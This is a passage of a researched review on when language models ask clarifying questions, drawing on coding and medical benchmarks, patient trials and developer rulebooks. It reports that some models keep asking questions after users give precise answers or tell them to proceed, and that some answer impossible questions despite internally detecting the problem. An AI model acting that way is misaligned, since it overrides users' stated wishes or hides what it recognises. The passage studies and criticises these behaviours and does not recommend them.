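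A model can also give the wrong figure when it has the user's details and can state the relevant rule. India withholds tax from investors who live abroad. GPT-4.1 could state the rate when asked, and when given a checklist it looked up the investor's profile every time, but it still quoted the pre-tax amount. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up what they needed without prompting and were right in all 20 runs.

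Tests of how often a model guesses when it doesn't know something usually use questions about the world that include all the necessary details. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model will notice when it is missing a fact about the person it is advising.

### When the instructions mention asking

In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) told ten models to reply with either an answer or a clarifying question, and to ask if a request was unclear. Depending on the model, they asked a clarifying question in response to 53% to 89% of the 1,020 opening requests, which were things like "Help me write a report." GPT-4.1 did so for 78% of these requests, compared with 0.3% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions.

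The two sets of requests are very different, because nobody can write a report without knowing its topic, while most trivia questions have one meaning that is more likely than the others. But the instructions probably account for much of such a large difference.

A simulated user then replied in one of six ways. The model was supposed to ask again if the reply was vague, and to answer if the reply was precise or the user declined to say more, for example with "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine."

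| Model | Answered after a precise reply | Asked again after a vague reply | Answered after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.8% | 67.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that models answer too soon, but their results contain at least as much evidence of models asking unnecessary questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a further question nearly two-thirds of the time after the user had given it exactly the information it requested. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept questioning 85% of the people who had told it to proceed. The smallest Qwen model seems to respect users' wishes only because it answered nearly everyone. Each model seems to tend towards either asking or answering, and adjusts too little to what the person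 has just said.

The case that models answer too early depends on the later turns. By the third turn, the user had replied unhelpfully twice, and the test generally still counted a question as the right move. All ten models did worse there than on the first turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 89% to 80%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 87% to 21%. I hesitate to call all of these early answers mistakes, since someone who has been vague twice may not know the answer. A conditional answer might suit them better than a third question, but the test did not include that option.

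### Programs with a detail left out

Programming has the advantage that a computer can check the result. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. A simple example of an unclear problem is "Output the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. Six models could ask questions, one at a time, before writing the program, and they got an answer if the question matched a deleted detail.

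| Model | Questions per problem (about 1.65 needed) | Correct programs, details deleted | Correct programs, full problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
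| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

Most models asked too few questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than it needed to, but many of its questions were about things that weren't missing. Its score fell 14 points when facts were deleted, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked hardly any questions, lost under 11. Letting Claude reason at length before replying didn't make it ask more.

The models were better at asking about units or decimal places than about how to break a tie or what order to make updates in. They also tended to stop after finding one missing detail. When two were missing, the best model asked about both in only 8% of problems, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that models underestimate how many facts they lack.

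When the researchers supplied the right questions and answers themselves, the models did nearly as well as they did with the full problem. This is good evidence that the missing answers mattered, because only the information changed.

Some of the deletions may have made a problem harder without making it ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, the editors removed a worked sample from a problem that still asked for the "shortest palindrome", a text that reads the same in both directions. The model produced one that was too long. It could have avoided this error without asking a question, by following the instruction it still had.

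### Diagnosis by conversation

In medicine, the best-known early result comes from *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), which turned medical exam questions into consultations. The model received the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could learn the rest by questioning a simulated patient. The models never asked questions unless explicitly given the option, and even then they asked none in most cases. With the option, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower than when they answered straight away, although GPT-4, the strongest of the four models in the main comparison, did better when it could ask.

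To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers edited GPT-3.5's conversations and had it answer again. Removing repeated questions raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Rewriting the remaining exchange as a paragraph brought the total gain to 5.7 points, making GPT-3.5 2.3 points more accurate than when it hadn't asked questions. So its questions had brought in useful facts, but it couldn't use them well in conversation form.

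In a separate step before each turn, the model explained what it still didn't know and rated its confidence. If the rating was low, it asked another question. This raised accuracy by 22.3% compared with only offering the option to ask, but it closed only about half of the accuracy gap between having the opening facts and having the full record.

Later work has confirmed that asking questions can help. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that lists possible diagnoses, then asks questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about which is correct. In the best case, it was about 27 percentage points more accurate than a model that answered immediately from the same incomplete facts.

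Even so, models do much better when they are given the facts. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 69% of cases correctly with full information and 35% when it had to gather the information itself. The difficulty of solving cases by conversation may explain some of this gap, but *MedRoundsQA* (2026) suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. It gave 60 difficult cases to resident physicians and to language models, with the same simulated patient and the same limit of 20 turns. The physicians got 48% right, nearly twice as many as the models. One model stopped after five turns and got 25% right.

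### Does requesting more lead to better answers?

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 invented but realistic blood-cancer cases. Their test, OncoRounds, requires a model to request information one item at a time, such as a blood count or a biopsy. The model has to commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan at the first visit, during the first week in hospital, and when planning long-term treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%.

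| Round | Average requests | Share of available information obtained | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First visit | 7.5 | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| First week in hospital | 4.2 | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| Long-term treatment | 1.8 | 25.7% | 51.2% |

Models that obtained a larger share of the available information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation of these models is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

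The correlation can't establish that. A model that knows more about leukaemia will be better at both choosing tests and interpreting the results, so its knowledge could account for both the requests and the score. Newer models also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.51, as one would expect if general ability explained much of the pattern. A weak model that requested every test might understand the results no better than before, just as GPT-4.1 looked up where the investor lived and then ignored it. Researchers could test this by giving each model the results it hadn't requested and measuring how much its score improved.

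I expect it would improve in the last round. By then, a correct diagnosis had to include the exact subtype of the cancer, which often depends on genetic tests, and several models requested only one or two items before answering. Many of them named the right disease but not the subtype. Scores therefore fell partly because the standard became stricter, even though completely wrong diagnoses dropped from 17.0% to 11.6%.

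The researchers also compare the models to novice doctors who close a case prematurely, but their evidence for this is weaker. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 1,008 records of the models' written reasoning and found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of them, although premature closure and stopping at the first plausible explanation were among the most common errors. The review left out incomplete investigations, which the researchers measured separately.

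The same review found good clinical reasoning in 91% of the records. The average score in the test was 56%, so a well-argued diagnosis is poor evidence that the model had enough facts. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the related problem of a model naming the right disease without having gathered the evidence for it.

### Why models answer too soon

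Researchers have proposed several explanations, and have tested few of them directly.

Su and Cardie blame the ratings that developers use in training. If raters judge one reply at a time and prefer answers that look helpful, a model will learn to answer rather than ask. This is plausible because a question looks useless until someone answers it, but Su and Cardie didn't test it. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model, one on ratings of single replies and the other on ratings of whole conversations, and compare how often they ask questions. Training a model to ask more shows that the habit can change, but doesn't show what caused it.

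Braitsch and colleagues suspect that models learn mainly from complete cases, in which someone has already gathered the facts. They didn't test this either. It may explain why models don't ask questions unprompted, but models are able to ask, since Li and colleagues got better questions from existing models using only instructions.

The effect of long conversations has been tested more. When Li and colleagues rewrote GPT-3.5's conversations as paragraphs containing the same patient facts, its accuracy rose. This is direct evidence, but only for one old model. Braitsch and colleagues suggest conversation length as a reason for the drop in the last round of OncoRounds, but this fits their figures badly. The conversation also grew between the first and second rounds, yet the share of information that models obtained didn't change. Perhaps the models had already settled on a diagnosis by the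 last round.

Instructions are probably the best-supported influence on whether a model asks questions. Li and colleagues' models never asked when they weren't given the option, and most of Luo and colleagues' models asked readily when they were given it. Without such instructions, a model may treat a question as a request for an answer, which it usually is.

A model may also detect the problem internally without this affecting what it writes. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that have no answer, such as a division by zero. A model's internal state while it processes text is a long list of numbers, and they found a pattern in these numbers that separated impossible questions from possible ones before the model had written a word. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the separation averaged 0.94 across 11 models, but the models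 often answered the impossible questions anyway.

When Du and Hu artificially strengthened the pattern, some models became more likely to point out that the question was impossible, while random changes of the same size had little effect. The pattern also had almost nothing in common with the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. That mismatch was largely present before the models were trained to follow instructions, which is some evidence that the ratings aren't the only cause. But these results are for impossible sums, which differ from questions with missing facts, and the researchers looked at missing facts only as a side test.

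In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) studied missing facts in 423 conversations. They used the internal states of open models to detect when a request was still incomplete, and had the model ask a question whenever it was. The detector performed far better than chance, but a simple program that only checked which words occurred in the conversation did as well. Across four models, asking at these points didn't reliably work better than letting the model reply as usual.

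Better detection would have helped only a little, because even a perfect detector scored only slightly higher. Most of the remaining shortfall came after the simulated user replied, when the model had the missing fact but didn't use it properly.

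## What happens when real people are asked

In many of the tests described so far, a simulated user had the missing facts and gave them when the model asked. Real people may not know which facts matter, answer incorrectly, or leave the conversation. The most informative studies of how people respond to questions are about health.

### What people leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is an Oxford-led randomised trial of whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two written scenarios to act out, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered.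 Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

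| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot did much worse than the chatbots did alone. They named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in no more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

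On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time alone and 69% of the time in conversation, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. Clarifying questions could help with the first drop by giving the model more facts. The second drop is larger, and it happened after the model had said something useful. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally named, 39% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. Questions might help here too if they let the model offer fewer, better suggestions.

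Some of the first drop may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, so a model that listed many conditions when working alone had an advantage over one that mentioned two in a chat.

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed. Seven of those participants added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

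Participants had all of that on the page, so they can't have left it out because they didn't know it. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details, and participants had to work out which details mattered. Someone with real gallstones would probably mention where it hurts, but might not remember how often the pain had come. One participant left facts out on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against them later.

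In two conversations about the headache scenario, participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The messages differed in a fact that mattered to the advice, and a single question would have revealed it, though Bean and colleagues present the case as inconsistency between very similar messages. GPT-4o should have told the second person to seek urgent help even without asking, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck is reason enough, however it began.

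The trial can't show whether more questions would have helped, because the researchers didn't compare a chatbot that asked questions with one that didn't. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones may do better, although those in the trial could already name a relevant condition nearly every time.

### Whether people want to be asked

Google researchers made the comparison that the Oxford trial lacked. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with a total of 163 people in the United States, who brought their own health questions. The researchers call their assistant a "Wayfinding AI" because it asks for context to find out what the person needs.

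In the first study, ten people tried two versions during an hour-long interview. One version answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other had instructions to ask at least four questions before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked first. One said that it was usually hard to know how much information to give, and that this version felt more like a real conversation. People who don't know what matters may therefore find questions a relief. But the participants had volunteered to talk about their symptoms for an hour, so they were probably more patient than most people.

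The second study compared an asking assistant with an ordinary Gemini model. This time, only one of ten people directly answered the assistant's questions. Some hadn't noticed them among the long answers, and one took them for rhetorical questions. Others asked about something else instead. A 56-year-old woman with a question about osteoporosis replied with her age and sex and told the assistant to be more specific about what she needed to do.

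Six people preferred the assistant that asked questions, and three preferred the ordinary one. Those three mostly felt that their question didn't need narrowing down, and they liked getting a comprehensive answer at once. They usually stopped after one or two messages.

Combining a question with an answer can work. In the first study, nine of ten people answered questions that followed an immediate reply. The replies in the second study were longer, and the questions sometimes came in the middle. Its participants also had a wider range of problems, including managing conditions they already knew they had, and may have had less reason to describe symptoms. If length was the main trouble, an assistant that needs a reply should keep its provisional answer short and put the question where people will see it.

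In the third study, the researchers put the questions in the main column of the conversation and the best answer so far in a panel beside it. Six people preferred this layout. Four preferred everything in one column, and one of those four found it less confusing. The researchers also tried hiding the answer behind a button, but everyone preferred to have it visible.

In the final study, 130 people used both the asking assistant, with its separate panel, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without being told which was which. The asking assistant included a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for Gemini. People preferred the asking assistant for helpfulness, for the relevance of its questions, and for how well it understood their goals and tailored its replies to their situation.

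Participants did not clearly prefer either assistant for ease of use, efficiency, progress towards their goal, or future use. This is surprising because people usually want to return to the more helpful of two tools. Perhaps the effort of answering questions offset the benefit of a more personal reply. When participants rated each assistant separately, though, they were more satisfied with the efficiency of the one that asked questions.

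Conversation length also depended on the kind of problem. When people wanted to know what was causing their symptoms, conversations averaged 5.0 turns with the asking assistant and 3.3 with Gemini. For other questions, such as one about a keto diet, they averaged 3.4 turns with the asking assistant and 4.4 with Gemini, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer conversations aren't necessarily better, but these figures fit the reasonable idea that people put up with more questions about an unexplained symptom than about a diet.

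The final study changed the assistant's behaviour and its layout at the same time, so people may have partly preferred the panel. More importantly, the researchers measured how people felt about the advice but did not report whether it was right. People can like advice that is wrong, since being asked questions may make them more willing to trust it, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

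### Taking a history before the visit

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested another Google system, a medical chatbot called AMIE, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. AMIE questioned patients by text up to five days before their urgent-care appointments. A hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them also attended the appointment.

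AMIE keeps running lists of possible diagnoses and missing facts, and uses them to choose its next question. Before giving its assessment, it summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. It then suggests possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who receives the transcript and a summary.

A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or severe distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No physician had to stop a chat, but they did speak up in three cases. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when a patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that the date of a past operation was in the future.

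The first two additions were a question about danger signs and safety-netting advice, probably the two most important parts of such a conversation. The number of interventions is also uncertain. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), published after the study appeared in *The Lancet* in October, says that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

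The absence of emergency stops does not show that AMIE is safe. If AMIE needed stopping in 3% of chats, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no such case in a hundred chats. The clinic had also screened out emergencies beforehand, and the researchers excluded patients who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint.

Eight weeks after each visit, doctors reviewed the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked it first in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75%, and included it on its list in 90%. Other doctors, who didn't know which suggestions came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors, but considered the clinic's treatment plans more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

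This comparison favoured the clinic's doctors in some ways, since they could examine patients and read both their records and AMIE's transcript. But the figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on the judgment of a doctor who could have seen AMIE's list before the appointment. If the list influenced the doctor, AMIE was partly scored against its own suggestions. In the 46 cases confirmed by a test, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

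The researchers also tracked AMIE's estimates after each turn. Its uncertainty fell by about the same amount whether or not it reached the right diagnosis, so an assistant that stops asking once its uncertainty is low enough could stop at the wrong answer. In successful conversations, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was already more accurate after the first turn and improved with further turns, while in unsuccessful ones it didn't improve. This difference is partly due to how success was defined, because a conversation counted as successful only if it ended with the right diagnosis.

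The clinic's doctors found the transcript helpful in 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read it and filled in a survey, and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, doctors said they could spend the visit checking the patient's story instead of collecting it, and that patients arrived with their thoughts in order. Patients liked being able to prepare for a short appointment.

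However, the study had no comparison group. Patients who spent the same time writing down their symptoms might have arrived just as well prepared. Google announced the study under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), but without a comparison group the study can't show that AMIE improved those relationships. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of the researchers worked for Google.

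### What it takes to answer

In the headache example, a drop-off of about 2% could be enough to make a conditional answer better than a question. We can't tell from these studies whether real drop-off is higher or lower.

Of the 114 patients who started a chat with AMIE, 14 didn't complete it. The recorded reasons were technical problems, exclusion rules and departures from the study's procedures, and nobody asked to stop. But the hospital paid the patients, they had an appointment coming up, and they knew that a physician was watching, all of which may have discouraged them from quitting. Recruitment was slow enough that the hospital raised the payment from $25 to $50 midway through, so many people may not have wanted to chat with AMIE, though the supervision or having to use a computer could also have put them off.

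In the Oxford trial, 101 people dropped out after the researchers assigned them to a group. That was roughly 6% to 8% of each group, including the control group, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Using a chatbot didn't seem to drive people away, but these chatbots weren't designed to keep asking questions. The figures also show that people easily abandon a task on a screen, even when they lose a payment by leaving.

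Older patients took longer to answer AMIE. The supervising physicians said these patients often typed slowly and had long lists of medicines and complicated histories. A long list makes a question about medicines more valuable, so an assistant that asks fewer questions of everyone who types slowly would often skip the people with the most to tell it. It could instead reduce patients' effort by letting them photograph their medicine packets or share a record, and then asking only about changes.

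The study probably understates this problem. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer, and about 7% of those enrolled couldn't finish because of trouble with their devices. Only 39% of participants said they were 50 or over, while people over 60 made more than half of all the clinic's urgent-care visits in that period.

There is even less evidence about language. The Boston clinic invited only patients whose records listed English as their primary language, and the Oxford trial required participants to speak English. Someone answering in a second language may struggle with "Is the pain dull or stabbing?" and reply with whichever word they recognise.

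Confidence with medical paperwork is a rough measure of health literacy. In Boston, 55% of patients felt extremely confident filling in medical forms, as did 61% of people in Google's final study. Neither paper reports whether less confident people had more trouble with the questions. They might benefit more from being asked, since one plain question is easier to deal with than a long answer full of exceptions.

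Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts chatting by text tended to ask two things at once, which made it harder for people to reply briefly. For example, "How long have you had the pain, and does anything make it worse?" needs two answers. The combined question about danger signs in the headache example needs only one, but if the person just says "no", the assistant can't be sure they considered every part.

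People may also understand a question but not want to answer it. Fewer than half of the Boston patients believed that AMIE would keep their information confidential, and a similar share thought it honest and trustworthy, though most would be happy to use it again. The study didn't measure whether the doubters held anything back. Researchers would need to compare what patients typed with their records or with what they later told the doctor.

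Some patients may find it easier to tell a chatbot something embarrassing. Brodeur and colleagues mention interviews about another hospital's chatbot, in which some patients said they trusted it more because it didn't judge them. In their own study, two patients told the chatbot they wanted help with something other than the complaint on their booking. One concern was about pregnancy and the other about mental health, so the researchers had to exclude both patients.

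### Effects on health

None of these studies showed whether an assistant's questions changed anyone's health. Participants in the Oxford trial did not have the condition in their scenario. Sayres and colleagues told participants not to act on what they read. The Boston researchers followed real patients for eight weeks, but they used the records to check diagnoses, and without a comparison group they couldn't have attributed a recovery to AMIE.

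Measuring what people do next would be more informative than asking what they like. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that tracked the care people intended to seek and the care they got after using a symptom checker. The researchers concluded that the symptom checker reduced people's uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. Getting appropriate care makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

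A trial that measured prevented harm directly would have to be very large. Suppose 2% of people who ask about a symptom have something serious, and an assistant that answers immediately misses one in ten of them. If asking questions halved the misses, they would fall from 2 to 1 per 1,000 people. Researchers would need about 23,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would also have to follow up everyone who left partway through the questions, because those are the people most likely to have been harmed by being asked.

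## Instructing and training an assistant to ask

Developers have to decide how readily their assistants ask questions long before anyone runs a large trial. They can instruct the model in writing to ask, train it to ask, or have it calculate the value of a question before each reply.

### Written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models, has had a rule about when to ask questions since at least February 2025. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Under this rule, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the time and effort a question takes from the user. It should usually make a first attempt and state its assumptions, unless a mistake would be too serious or a misunderstanding too likely, as when the model is acting in the world instead of just writing.

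The rule is a guideline, the lowest level of authority for an instruction in the Spec. OpenAI lets users and developers override guidelines implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly allows it to swear. By the same logic, "quick q, boarding now" could override the guideline on clarifying questions. That is sensible for a question about tablet strength but not for one about a head injury, because someone in a hurry may still have a brain bleed.

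OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand what people intend in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed.

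According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous question if possible, and ask for clarification as needed. It should also check when it expects the user might not endorse a request on reflection. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples are too obvious to help with difficult cases. In the bank details case, for example, hardly anyone would argue for paying, because a changed account number is a familiar sign of fraud, the money may be impossible to recover, and asking takes seconds. It would be more useful to know what the agent should do when the electricity bill is 15% higher than last month.

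Cornelißen notes that the new Spec also warns against treating a request made in one context as a lasting preference. An assistant that remembers old chats could easily make this mistake. A user who said "just answer" when asking about a recipe in March hasn't agreed to get advice about their medicines in June without being asked any questions.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude takes a similar position. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, avoid assuming too much about what the person "really" wants, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should try to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are easy to see and reverse. The constitution says that stopping to ask is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

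Some developers also publish their system prompts, the instructions that a chat assistant receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic's late 2025 prompts for its Claude apps were more specific than the constitution. They told Claude to do its best with a request, even an ambiguous one, before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question in a reply. This spares people a string of questions and works well when they can easily correct a wrong guess. It works less well for the headache, where the adviser should ask about several danger signs at once before advising on tablets.

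Instructions can also go out of date. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, covers turns that end before the work is done, caution that builds up, and instructions written for earlier models. An instruction that made an older model ask often enough could make a newer one stop too often, so developers need to recheck their instructions when they change models.

None of these documents specifies how likely or how harmful a mistake must be to justify a question. A numerical threshold might not help much, because the model would still have to estimate the harm. A larger problem is that instructions seem to change how often models ask more than they improve models' judgment about when to ask. Luo and colleagues told models to ask about unclear requests, and the models did so readily, but some kept asking after a precise reply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites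 its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and that the company is testing new training methods to teach them its values.

### Judging a question by the conversation that follows

Su and Cardie suspect that raters who judge one reply at a time undervalue questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi's *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposed judging replies by what happens in later turns instead. As Pranav M R and colleagues describe the method, simulated users who mean different things by the same request each answer the assistant's clarifying question. Training then favours the question whose answers best help the model work out what each user meant.

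Some users who ask when *MasterChef Junior* starts mean the American series, and others mean the British one. If they are evenly split, giving the American date satisfies half of them and scores 0.5, while asking which country they mean lets the model satisfy everyone and scores 1. If 95% mean the American series, the date scores 0.95 and asking still scores 1, even though most people would find the question annoying. The score therefore also has to include the user's effort. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, asking scores 0.9, which is better than giving the date in the first case but worse in the second.

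Zhang, Knox and Choi found that models trained this way recovered the different readings better than models trained on judgments of the reply alone. This supports the suspicion that judging only the reply makes models ask too little, though it doesn't show how much this has affected commercial assistants. The researchers also used the method to train models to answer directly when they didn't need clarification.

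### Learning from a simulated user

A developer who wants to reward good questions has to know which facts were missing. Pranav M R and colleagues solve this by starting with a complete request and deleting parts of it. Their assistant writes descriptions for an image generator, and each training conversation goes as follows:

1. A language model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate details, and writes a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the car red?"
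2. The program hides between 1 and 15 of the details, choosing important ones more often. A language model rewrites the rest as a short, natural request.
3. The assistant asks questions one at a time. A simulated user who has the full description answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes its own full description, and another model checks how many of the hidden details it contains.

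The reward is the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered. The assistant has 32 conversations about each request, and the training compares each conversation's reward, *r*<sub>j</sub>, with the average for that request:

$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i$$

Training makes the choices in a conversation more likely if its *A*<sub>j</sub> is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a request leaves out four details and the assistant recovers two of them in the average conversation. A conversation in which it recovers three has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If the assistant can guess a detail from the request alone, it will recover that detail in nearly every conversation, which raises the average too. It therefore gets almost no credit for the guess, and training mostly rewards what it learned by asking.

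The researchers trained one copy of the assistant with a patient user who answered every question, and another with an impatient user who could stop. If the assistant may ask up to *B* questions, the chance that the impatient user answers no more than *b* of them is

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

With ten questions allowed, about 3% of impatient users stop after one answer, 35% answer no more than five, and 15% answer all ten. The researchers assumed this distribution rather than estimating it from real conversations.

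They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 290 requests and tested it on 78 new ones. The table shows the average share of hidden details recovered. In the middle two columns, the assistant had to ask one question per hidden detail unless the user stopped first. In the last column, it could also stop asking at any point.

| Assistant | No questions | Patient user | Impatient user | Impatient user, assistant free to stop |
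| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% | about 28% | about 13% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% | 57.7% |

Training made little difference when the assistant couldn't ask questions, so most of the improvement came from better conversations rather than better guesses. The untrained model asked poor questions when it had to ask, and when it was free to stop, it rarely asked any and did no better than it had without questions.

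Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient too. The researchers expected it to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. But the reward weighted every hidden detail equally, so the assistant gained little by asking about one before another. A reward that weighted some details far more than others would test the idea better.

When the trained assistants were free to stop, they usually stopped too soon. With patient users, the assistant trained on such users asked an average of 1.9 fewer questions than when it had to ask one for each hidden detail, and the other asked 4.8 fewer. Both recovered less information as a result. This is most likely because neither had practised stopping, since the program fixed the number of questions throughout training. Stopping early isn't necessarily wrong, as a real person might gladly give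 up a few details to avoid several questions. But the assistants can't have learned to make that trade, because the reward didn't penalize questions.

### What people did with the trained assistant

The same researchers then ran a study with 76 people, who completed 456 sessions. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request for a picture as close to it as possible. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point and have the picture made. Each person had three sessions with the untrained model and three with the model trained on patient users, in random order.

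| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the picture | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows compare the result with the original photograph or its full description, before and after the questions. The trained assistant's gains were about twice as large, although people answered fewer questions and finished sooner. It is hard to say how much a gain of 0.016 would matter to someone looking at the picture, because a model, rather than people, scored the similarity.

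The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained model's, after adjustment, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The trained assistant also asked fewer yes-or-no questions. These differences may be a side effect of the training, which limited the number of questions but not their length, so the assistant could gain by getting more out of each one. Someone on a phone might prefer five short questions to three long ones.

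Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had already said enough. Longer questions may also have tired them. The counts and times can't distinguish between these explanations, though the better results make the first more plausible.

This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions, but it doesn't show when to ask, because both models had to ask a question every turn until the person stopped them. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they always had the answer. People who ask for advice often don't have the answers to an assistant's questions, and many are still working out what they want.

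The reward would need to change before it could train an adviser. A picture with nine of its ten details right is close to what the person wanted, but one missing detail can make advice dangerous. An assistant that learned nine facts about a headache but missed the head injury would recover 90% of the hidden details and could still send someone with a brain bleed home with ibuprofen. The method can weight details differently, but when the researchers tried this, it barely changed their scores for pictures. The weights would matter far more in medicine, and someone would have to set them.

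### Rewards for importance and timing

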